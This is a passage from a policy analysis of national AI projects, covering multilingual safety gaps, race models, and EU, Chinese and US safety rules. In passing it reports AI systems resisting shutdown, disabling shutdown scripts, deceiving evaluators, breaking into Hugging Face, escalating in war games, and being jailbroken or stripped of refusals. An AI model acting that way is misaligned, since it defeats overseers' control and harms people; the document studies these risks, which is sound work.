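Developers can also use the African data to fix the problem. After Azime and colleagues fine-tuned two models on safe and unsafe requests paired with suitable answers, many of the garbled responses became proper refusals or redirections. They also trained filters to recognise harmful requests before these reach a model. The filters have 270 million parameters each and performed about as well as systems up to 30 times their size.

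Aziz and colleagues explain why a repair may not need much data. In every language they tested, a model's internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but in less common languages this signal was weaker and often too weak to trigger a refusal. They trained a simple classifier to detect the signal in well-resourced languages, then adjusted its threshold, without retraining the model. This helped Qwen and Gemma even without examples from the new language, while Llama benefited from some examples.

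In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) of Chunghwa Telecom's research laboratories describe a filter they built for Taiwanese users. They started with Meta's Llama Guard, a model that labels requests safe or unsafe, and fine-tuned it on 16,267 local examples using a single graphics processor. Most of the examples came from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and posts on a popular bulletin board. To get more borderline cases, they had an uncensored model turn harmless questions into harmful ones, and people checked the results.

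They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged requests that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a test with 133 harmful requests and 532 harmless ones, the Taiwanese version of Llama Guard missed about 8 harmful requests, compared with 58 for the original. It blocked one harmless request instead of 14, which lowered the false positive rate from 0.026 to 0.002. Its F1 score was 0.965, compared with 0.676 for the original.

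The foreign filters could process Chinese, but their mistakes show the value of local knowledge about what Taiwanese people find acceptable. About 69 per cent of the harmful requests that Llama Guard missed used a style of mock question, common on Taiwanese forums, that can make an insult look like idle curiosity. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, blocked 21 harmless requests. Of these, 18 were about politics, including one for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

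The test examples came from the same collection as the training data, so the filter would probably score below 0.965 in real use. On ToxicChat, a separate English-language collection, the Taiwanese filter scored 0.645 and the original scored 0.538, so the local training had at least not reduced the filter's general ability.

Like any filter outside the model, the Taiwanese one can't stop someone who runs a downloaded model without it.

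### The capability at which the gap matters

Most multilingual safety tests cover subjects such as toxic language and child safety, where failures can do serious harm without causing a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum found little coverage of advanced cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. For these dangers, it recommends measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that answers every question about pathogens provides almost no uplift if it can only give information found in a school textbook.

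A weak model with poor safeguards can be less dangerous than a strong one with good safeguards. Suppose a small model answers 70 per cent of an attacker's requests, but each answer raises the attacker's chance of success by only 0.01 percentage points. A much stronger model answers only 2 per cent, but each answer raises the chance by 5 points. On average, a request to the weak model adds 0.007 points to the attacker's chance of success, while a request to the strong one adds 0.1 points, about 14 times as much.

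Repeated attempts make the strong model even more dangerous. If each attempt independently had a 2 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 100 times would have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring might stop that person if the model ran on a company's servers, but not if it ran on a private computer.

The risk from a locally adapted model also depends on what else an attacker can get. A Thai model with eight billion parameters adds almost nothing to the risk of a pandemic if an attacker can download a far stronger model and easily remove its refusals. According to CAISI, people can remove the refusals of any open-weight model they host themselves. Accidental damage to safeguards from fine-tuning makes little difference to an attacker who would have removed them anyway.

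The gap starts to matter for catastrophic risk when a model can substantially help an amateur with a weapon of mass destruction, or carry out a major cyberattack largely by itself, and no equally capable model is already available without safeguards. Nobody has identified the exact point at which this happens, but there are some markers.

The best Chinese open-weight models have probably passed the point where weak safeguards against biological misuse are a catastrophic risk, at least by the standard American developers applied to themselves. Several of those developers added such safeguards as a precaution in 2025, so the level their leading models reached that year is a reasonable marker. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It found GLM-5.2, released two months later, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

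Overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. An older result suggests that DeepSeek-R1 has real knowledge of virology. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a summary and translation of a CNAS report, gives the model a score of 38.6 per cent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 per cent. But answering virology questions is easier than making a virus in a laboratory.

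UK AISI and CAISI tested cyberattacks more directly by giving Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network and telling it to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished six or seven times. The network was small and had no active defenders. Kimi K3 can therefore attack some poorly protected organisations without help, but the test isn't evidence that it could disable a country's power supply. Poor safeguards on open-weight models already make serious cybercrime easier, but are not yet clearly a catastrophic danger in this area.

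Most national models are well below these levels, though size is a poor way to tell. In the tests for South Korea's contest, K-Exaone 2.0, with 750 billion parameters, scored 31 for general ability, while Motif 3, with 314 billion, scored 47. Governments would do better to test for the dangerous abilities directly. Some of that testing has to be local because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the same information can be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

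Local adaptation could add more risk when a company lets customers fine-tune a powerful closed model on its servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Attackers can't access the model's weights, so its refusals are a real obstacle to them, and harmless local training could weaken those refusals. The company would then have to rely more on its filters and monitoring to prevent misuse.

A government might also use an adapted model as an agent, for instance to run part of a tax system or a power grid. Such a system could cause harm without an attacker. If it started with the faults found in DeepSeek's latest model, it might resist being switched off. The Seoul and African studies tested whether models refuse harmful requests, so they can't show whether local training makes such faults better or worse.

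## Whether national AI projects intensify a race

Mathematical models of technology races give some support to the worry that new national AI projects make other developers hurry. The support is strongest when competitors are similar in strength and much weaker when one is far behind.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

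Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains dse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by d, so it loses d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

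s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five.

When µ is high, skill counts for more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. If µ is 3 and e is 0.5, up to six teams will all choose complete safety, so going from two teams to six adds no danger.

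Knowing rivals' progress can make the race more dangerous. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. Teams that discover they are close cut their precautions to win. With two teams, and µ and e both 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

In this version, a team that is far behind does not affect the risk. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.6 and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level then equals its lead, 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent. A new national project with a capability of 0.2 leaves the risk at 70 per cent, but one with a capability of 0.8 raises it to 90 per cent.

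Extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five.

The model includes only disasters that the winner causes. A national project that came tenth could still lose control of its system or release a dangerous one. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the loser affect safety too, and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect grows relative to the winner's. Safety is then partly a public good, so each state has less reason to provide it.

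### What later models change

Emery-Xu and colleagues also add luck, so the state with the higher score usually wins, but not always. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from states that learn they are close. Ignorance of a rival's progress contributed to the development of the first nuclear bomb. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb, later said he would have done nothing for the American one if he had known that Germany would fail.

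Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can stop racing at any time. The risk of disaster grows with the technology of whichever firm is ahead. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. Fudenberg and Koh say this argument extends to more than two firms. But both firms may race until disaster strikes if the news travels too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is probably reckless. These results make secret national projects more worrying than open ones, since rivals can't tell whether a secret project has stopped.

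In other models, the number of competitors matters more. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that they do so because a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part.

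*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how laboratories of equal strength would behave after AI automates machine-learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Number of laboratories | Computing used for capability research | Length of this period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
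| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the assumed 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the changes between rows are more informative than the levels. The table is also based on the assumption that total danger stays the same if more laboratories work at the same pace. If each laboratory brings its own danger, adding more doesn't always make the others race harder, but the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculated.

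Gan assumes that every new laboratory has as much computing power as the existing ones, so the results apply much better to a fourth frontier company than to a Swiss university. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool, which also poorly describes national projects that bring new public money, although all developers compete for the same limited supply of advanced chips.

A weak competitor could still be dangerous if it gambled to catch up. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe a situation in which the leading state pauses for fear of losing control, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the United States is the leader, South Korea fits that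 description better than China does.

People seem to take more risks when they fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour helped to explain the unsafe choices, which did not depend on appetite for risk alone. A government has more advisers than the participants did, but voters may also blame it for coming last.

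### Two contests with different aims

A few American and Chinese developers are competing to build the world's most capable AI. Most other governments with AI projects are competing more modestly, for a capable model or data centre that foreigners can't switch off.

South Korea has gone further than most countries by requiring teams in its contest for national models to train them in the country. The Korea Times (2025) put the public investment at around 200 billion won ($136 million). Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, give a total budget of about $350 million, which they call a rounding error compared with what American laboratories spend.

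The models are good but not close to the frontier. Motif 3 had the contest's best score for general ability in August 2026, at 47, but the best Claude Opus model scored 63, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026). In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a competitor this far behind would not affect the leader's precautions.

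The European Union plans to spend more, but on computing. It is offering €10 billion for seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (ABC News, *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). But in July only about €1 billion was committed (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, 2026). India approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.25 billion in 2024. Japan announced at least 10 trillion yen of support for chips and AI by 2030, partly to revive its chip industry. In the United Arab Emirates, the company G42 is building a huge data centre that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will run.

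Governments justify these projects on grounds of independence and international standing. European leaders fear that foreign suppliers could "weaponize" Europe's dependence on them, and the American withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 made that easier to imagine. Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* says that the Korean project began with the stated goal of joining the world's top three AI powers and a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading models.

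A country that wants independence can stop once its own model is good enough for its hospitals and ministries, but one that wants a high rank has to speed up whenever the leaders do. Korea's 95 per cent target required a score above 57 in August, and the required score would rise by about 9.5 points if the leading models' scores rose by ten. After Korea's models fell short, its science ministry considered putting its resources into one large model instead of several. That may be a sensible use of money, but it also shows how a target based on rank makes a government that falls behind try to go faster.

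### Whether the smaller contest feeds the larger one

So far, national projects seem to follow the frontier race more than they drive it. Their spending on models is too small to worry OpenAI or Moonshot, but spending on infrastructure is much larger. In July, Korean companies announced a plan to invest $919 billion in data centres, more than 2,000 times the budget of the model contest. Kan and colleagues expect them to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Public support for such projects in the name of sovereignty could therefore help the leading American companies go faster.

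Skilled people may also move towards the leaders. The Korean government offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only one, Upstage, accepted. Motif, which has fewer than 30 employees, lost its government support in August despite having the best benchmark scores. Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave Korea to find funding and computing power.

Open weights could spread progress faster than money or people. All four remaining Korean teams published their models in July. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost only about $15 million, and they rank it as the best open-weight model from outside China at the time. If more countries can afford models like that, the number of capable developers could grow quickly. But laboratories well ahead of Motif 3 have little to learn from it, so it is more likely to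 help other countries catch up than to advance the frontier.

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published all its findings about AI capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. This is a reason to welcome openness, but real releases fall far short of what the model assumes, because developers publish weights after a delay and keep some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings without sharing their own.

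Governments and companies often present releasing open models as a way for their country to win the AI race. The US government's 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, called for leading open models "founded on American values". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote in 2026 that a strong open ecosystem was essential to American leadership in AI.

Huang also has a commercial reason to support open models and sovereign AI. Kan and colleagues, who write for investors, explain that Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to use most new computing capacity. Nvidia would then depend on a few customers, most of which are also trying to design their own chips. Every country that builds its own AI gives Nvidia another customer. In South Korea, for example, SK Group has committed to two gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Naver to another 200 megawatts. Nvidia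 earns the same from a chip whether the model trained on it makes the world safer or more dangerous, so its support for sovereign AI is poor evidence about risk.

### Foreign competition as a reason to relax rules

Politicians and companies have used foreign competition to argue against safety rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A month later, OpenAI asked the US government to protect AI companies from state laws and gave China's progress as one reason. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive.

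Critics of halting superintelligence development make the same kind of argument. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion and develop superintelligence. The institute warned that if the United States alone paused, China would gain an enormous advantage.

Any competitor named in these arguments was China or the United States. Nobody seems to have relaxed a safety rule because Switzerland or India was building a language model. National projects could still weaken rules in their own countries if a government was lenient with a company it hoped would become the national champion.

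Racing can also do damage even if no one repeals a rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing takes time and money from safety research, promotes secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

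### Conflict between systems that serve different states

National AI systems could also worsen a crisis between states. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes conflict between AI agents from miscoordination, where agents fail to work together, and collusion, where they work together in ways people don't want. Conflict is the main danger between systems that serve rival governments, because each side knows things the other doesn't and neither can be sure the other will keep a promise.

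A simple bargaining problem shows how separate AI systems could lead to a war that neither side wants. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If both think A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A expects to get 50 from a war and B expects 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose A's AI system puts A's chance of winning at 80 per cent, while B's puts it at 50 per cent. A expects 70 from a war and won't accept less. B expects 40, so it will give up no more than 60. They can't agree on a split, even though at least one estimate must be wrong.

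Differences between AI systems add to the danger here, because two states with the same model and the same evidence would be less likely to disagree about their chances of winning. A system trained on one country's military history might also mistake another country's warning for preparations to attack. But governments disagree about their chances largely because they keep their own strengths secret, and using the same model would not change that.

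Experiments with language models also suggest that giving every country the same model does not prevent escalation. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same model. They tried five models, and all five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers. Threats led to escalation more often than to concessions, and no model chose to give way. In one scenario, a model read that its opponent was trying to overthrow its government, and that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Such instructions encourage extreme choices, so the results are better evidence of what models may do under pressure than of how often a real adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

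A model's nationality also doesn't reliably predict how aggressive it is. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, compared seven models in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2 recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but so did American models from Meta and Google.

The danger depends on how much authority governments give these systems. Officials have time to question bad estimates from an advisory system, but a system that can move forces or launch cyberattacks by itself may start an exchange of attacks before officials on the two sides have spoken. Hui worries that no country can safely opt out of military competition, and a government that insists on human approval may likewise fear being too slow.

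### Whether self-reliant states would be calmer

Supporters of national AI can reply that dependence also causes fear. A country with a decent model of its own has less to lose if a rival builds a better one, so its enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, is lower. When teams don't know anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by enmity, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. National projects could therefore double the number of competitors without adding risk if they also halved what each competitor stood to lose.

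Roussel and colleagues similarly find that, in a model of two superpowers, a pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks. Pausing can even be in each state's own interest if both are sufficiently afraid of losing control of AI.

The United States and China have the most capable AI systems and still fear each other. A system that reassures the country that owns it may also alarm its neighbours, especially if it can find flaws in their computer networks. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, includes the possibility that a rival will try to stop a country from building up its AI. Self-reliance is more likely to ease fears when the system is plainly for civilian use, such as a hospital assistant that works only in Finnish.

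Middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the United States or China, might also press those two countries for restraint. Nuclear history suggests that they don't need the dangerous technology themselves to do this. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it began the campaign at the United Nations that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, while India, which had its own nuclear programme, refused to sign.

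Expertise from a national project can still help. Sweden once worked towards a nuclear bomb but gave it up. In 1976 it proposed an international group of scientists to study how to detect nuclear tests from ground vibrations, and the group's work later helped make a test ban easier to verify. Engineers who have trained a national model might similarly inspect American and Chinese AI systems on behalf of everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this could be valuable, because rivals find it easier to stop when each can quickly confirm that the other has.

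Some middle powers have more leverage through the chip supply chain than a national model could give them. South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a country that makes its money by supplying AI developers may not want to slow the race. South Korea would find it harder to call for a pause while its companies were spending $919 billion on data centres and hoping to rent them to American laboratories.

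Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-backed developer that puts safety before speed can sometimes make private competitors more careful. The University of Chicago mentions Switzerland as a country trying something similar. But rivals in a race have reason to respond only to a competitor that might win, and Switzerland's model, Apertus, is too far behind the frontier to do so. Apertus may have more influence on other governments that are deciding what a public model should be for.

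### Whether racing makes AI systems more alike

If national developers all chase the same benchmarks, their systems may lose the differences that were supposed to make a world of many systems safer. For example, the scoring and the 95 per cent target in South Korea's contest both rewarded Korean models for doing well on the same kind of benchmark as leading foreign models. More capable models may also make more similar mistakes, though the evidence is mixed.

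The rules did protect one kind of independence by requiring teams to train the parts of their models themselves, though they could copy foreign designs. The government disqualified Naver for using parts of Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. It also spent about $45 million on data, much of it Korean books, news articles and broadcasts, and shared this among all the teams. The shared data probably made the Korean models less like foreign ones but more like each other.

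Competition can also encourage variety. SK Telecom did well partly by applying its model to manufacturing and defence, and Upstage by using Korean-made chips. Motif built its own architecture instead of copying a foreign one. A small developer that can't beat OpenAI at everything has a good reason to specialise, so national models may converge in general ability but come to be used for different things.

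If models become more alike, the race could get worse. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide whether to release a product early or test it for longer. Releasing first is most valuable when the rival's product is also safe, because a rival with an unsafe product would have to withdraw it anyway. The more similar the two technologies are, the more likely both are safe if one is, so similarity gives each firm a stronger reason to release early.

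Two national models built on Llama could be in this position if they competed for the same customers. Models with unrelated faults would have less reason to rush, which is an argument for real technical diversity that doesn't depend on what happens after a failure. But according to Choi and colleagues, when technologies are very similar and testing is poor, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, and the release comes too late.

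Governments that want different systems could reward difference directly. South Korea, for example, could give points to models that catch mistakes the leading American and Chinese models miss. A team could then do well without matching those models on everything else, so it would have less reason to copy them.

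## Whether common safety rules can coexist with different values

Two governments can want very different AI systems and still agree that neither system should help anyone start a pandemic. A common safety floor would build on such agreements by setting a small number of safety requirements that every system must meet, whatever its values. Beyond those requirements, each society could decide how its models discuss religion, politics or family life.

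In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, backed by more than 200 public figures including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), argued that nations that can't yet agree on what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

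### Rules without shared values

Much work on AI alignment assumes that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree about ethics. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat this as an optional axiom. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry. The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, drop the axiom because many moral disagreements seem to persist despite education and discussion.

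The philosopher Richard Rorty compared moral progress to sewing a huge, many-coloured quilt. In a picture of society based on his comparison, communities are the patches, and conventions, laws and institutions are the stitches. Drivers heading for different places obey the same traffic laws, and legislators who disagree about nearly everything follow the same procedures. People may obey a rule because they respect the process behind it, because it suits them, or because they fear punishment. A minimum set of common safety rules could work the same way, with each country accepting it for its own reasons.

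Leibo and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more information about where they are and whom they serve. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and the systems would keep adjusting in response to people's approval or disapproval. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority. The maker of a base model could keep basic guardrails while local developers adapted the rest. Many national models already have roughly this structure, although fine-tuning can accidentally weaken the guardrails.

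This approach suits some catastrophic dangers better than others. Leibo and colleagues think the main danger from power-seeking AI is that one person, company or system concentrates power, so they want several centres of authority that can monitor and punish one another. That would help against lock-in. But this kind of feedback corrects behaviour after it has gone wrong, which is too late once a pathogen is spreading. Such dangers need rules set in advance, which is the best reason to have common minimum safety rules even where values differ.

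Leibo and colleagues also explain why common minimum safety rules would be hard to establish. Countries may hesitate to start because they fear that others won't join. Once a scheme exists, each country can benefit from the others' precautions while skipping its own, and an AI race makes that more tempting.

Scientists from rival countries have been able to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met to draw up *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which they revised over several rounds of comments to reflect points of broad agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, argues that competitors can share some safety work without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information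 about aviation safety. One example is work on risk thresholds, the measured levels of danger at which a developer has to act. Both documents are about what to research, though, and it is easier to agree that thresholds need study than to agree on a specific threshold that would stop a product.

### What the EU, China and the United States require

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by following a voluntary code that covers risk assessment, security and incident reporting (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

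Developers still do most of the testing. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, as European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained in Yicai's report on the new EU powers (2026). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

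China began by regulating what AI systems tell the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The rules require answers to uphold "core socialist values", and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

More recent Chinese documents focus more on what AI systems do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, describes models that deceive their evaluators, disable their shutdown scripts, or launch unrequested cyberattacks. It also calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risk. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. Separate guidelines from May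 2026 require developers of AI agents to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Developers can commission outside safety assessments but don't have to, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, so its clearest requirements come from California. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The federal government tests some models by agreement with their developers. It can also use export controls to force a developer to withdraw a model, as it did with Fable, without first publishing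 a standard that the model has failed.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main catastrophic dangers named | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control (California) |
| Who tests | Developers, with checks by the Commission | Developers and regulators, with optional outside tests | Developers, with federal tests by agreement |
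| What can happen on failure | Orders to fix or withdraw the model, and fines | Suspension of a public service | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California, and federal export controls |

### Where the rules overlap and where they leave gaps

American, European and Chinese safety frameworks already list similar dangers. OpenAI wrote one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risk, and loss of control. The 2025 edition of the Chinese framework warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In September 2026, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

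Priorities still differ. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #24*, described a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The report accepted that AI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. American and European officials don't all rank it highly either. President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in September 2026, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

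People who agree on the dangers still disagree about what to do. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier AI worldwide with China's cooperation, while keeping democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". Gabriel Wagner, who writes for *AI Safety in China*, nonetheless told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. A rival is unlikely to accept minimum safety rules if the people proposing them also say they want to keep it behind.

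The two governments did agree at a summit later in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither step commits anyone to a safety requirement. In late November the EU was still trying to win support for a global pact, Uuk reports.

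Developers could exploit several gaps in the rules. The strictest European duties depend on what companies declare about their own models, such as how much computing power they used, so a company could try to avoid these duties by understating that figure. Campaigners want the EU to build the capacity to check such declarations. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which could leave out a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

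Open weights create a larger gap. China's registration rules cover services for the Chinese public, so a company could satisfy them with a filtered chatbot and publish the unfiltered weights for anyone to run. The EU could order the model off its market but couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded, a weakness of open models that TC260 also acknowledges.

### A joint test in ten languages

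Common minimum safety rules need tests that different countries trust. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tried to build such tests. The paper names neither the United States nor China as a participant.

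The institutes tested two open-weight models, France's Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute ran the tests and gave the others a guide for evaluating the answers. A third model evaluated every answer, and people who knew the language then checked its evaluations.

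Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Averaged over the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent, and no language fell more than about 15 per cent below English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking attempts. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages.

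These averages can make the automated judge look more reliable than it was. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 10.6 per cent in Mandarin and 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Its most common mistake was accepting harmful answers that began with a warning. One request, for example, was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but a human reviewer rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

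The exercise is an encouraging sign for shared testing among friendly governments. Reviewers sometimes accepted an answer in English but not in another language, or the reverse. In more than 80 per cent of these cases, the reason was that the model had said something different. Reviewers' personal opinions mattered much less, so nine governments and institutions with different legal traditions could apply roughly the same standard.

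It is weaker evidence about shared minimum rules for catastrophic dangers. None of the test requests was about making a biological weapon, attacking a power grid or escaping human control. Most results came from a single run, and few people checked each language. Governments could also share these requests freely, whereas a good test of weapons knowledge contains information that they would hesitate to send to an ally, let alone a rival. One possible solution, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists as a research priority, is hardware that lets a developer prove it has kept a commitment without revealing its secrets.

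### Who decides what counts as harm

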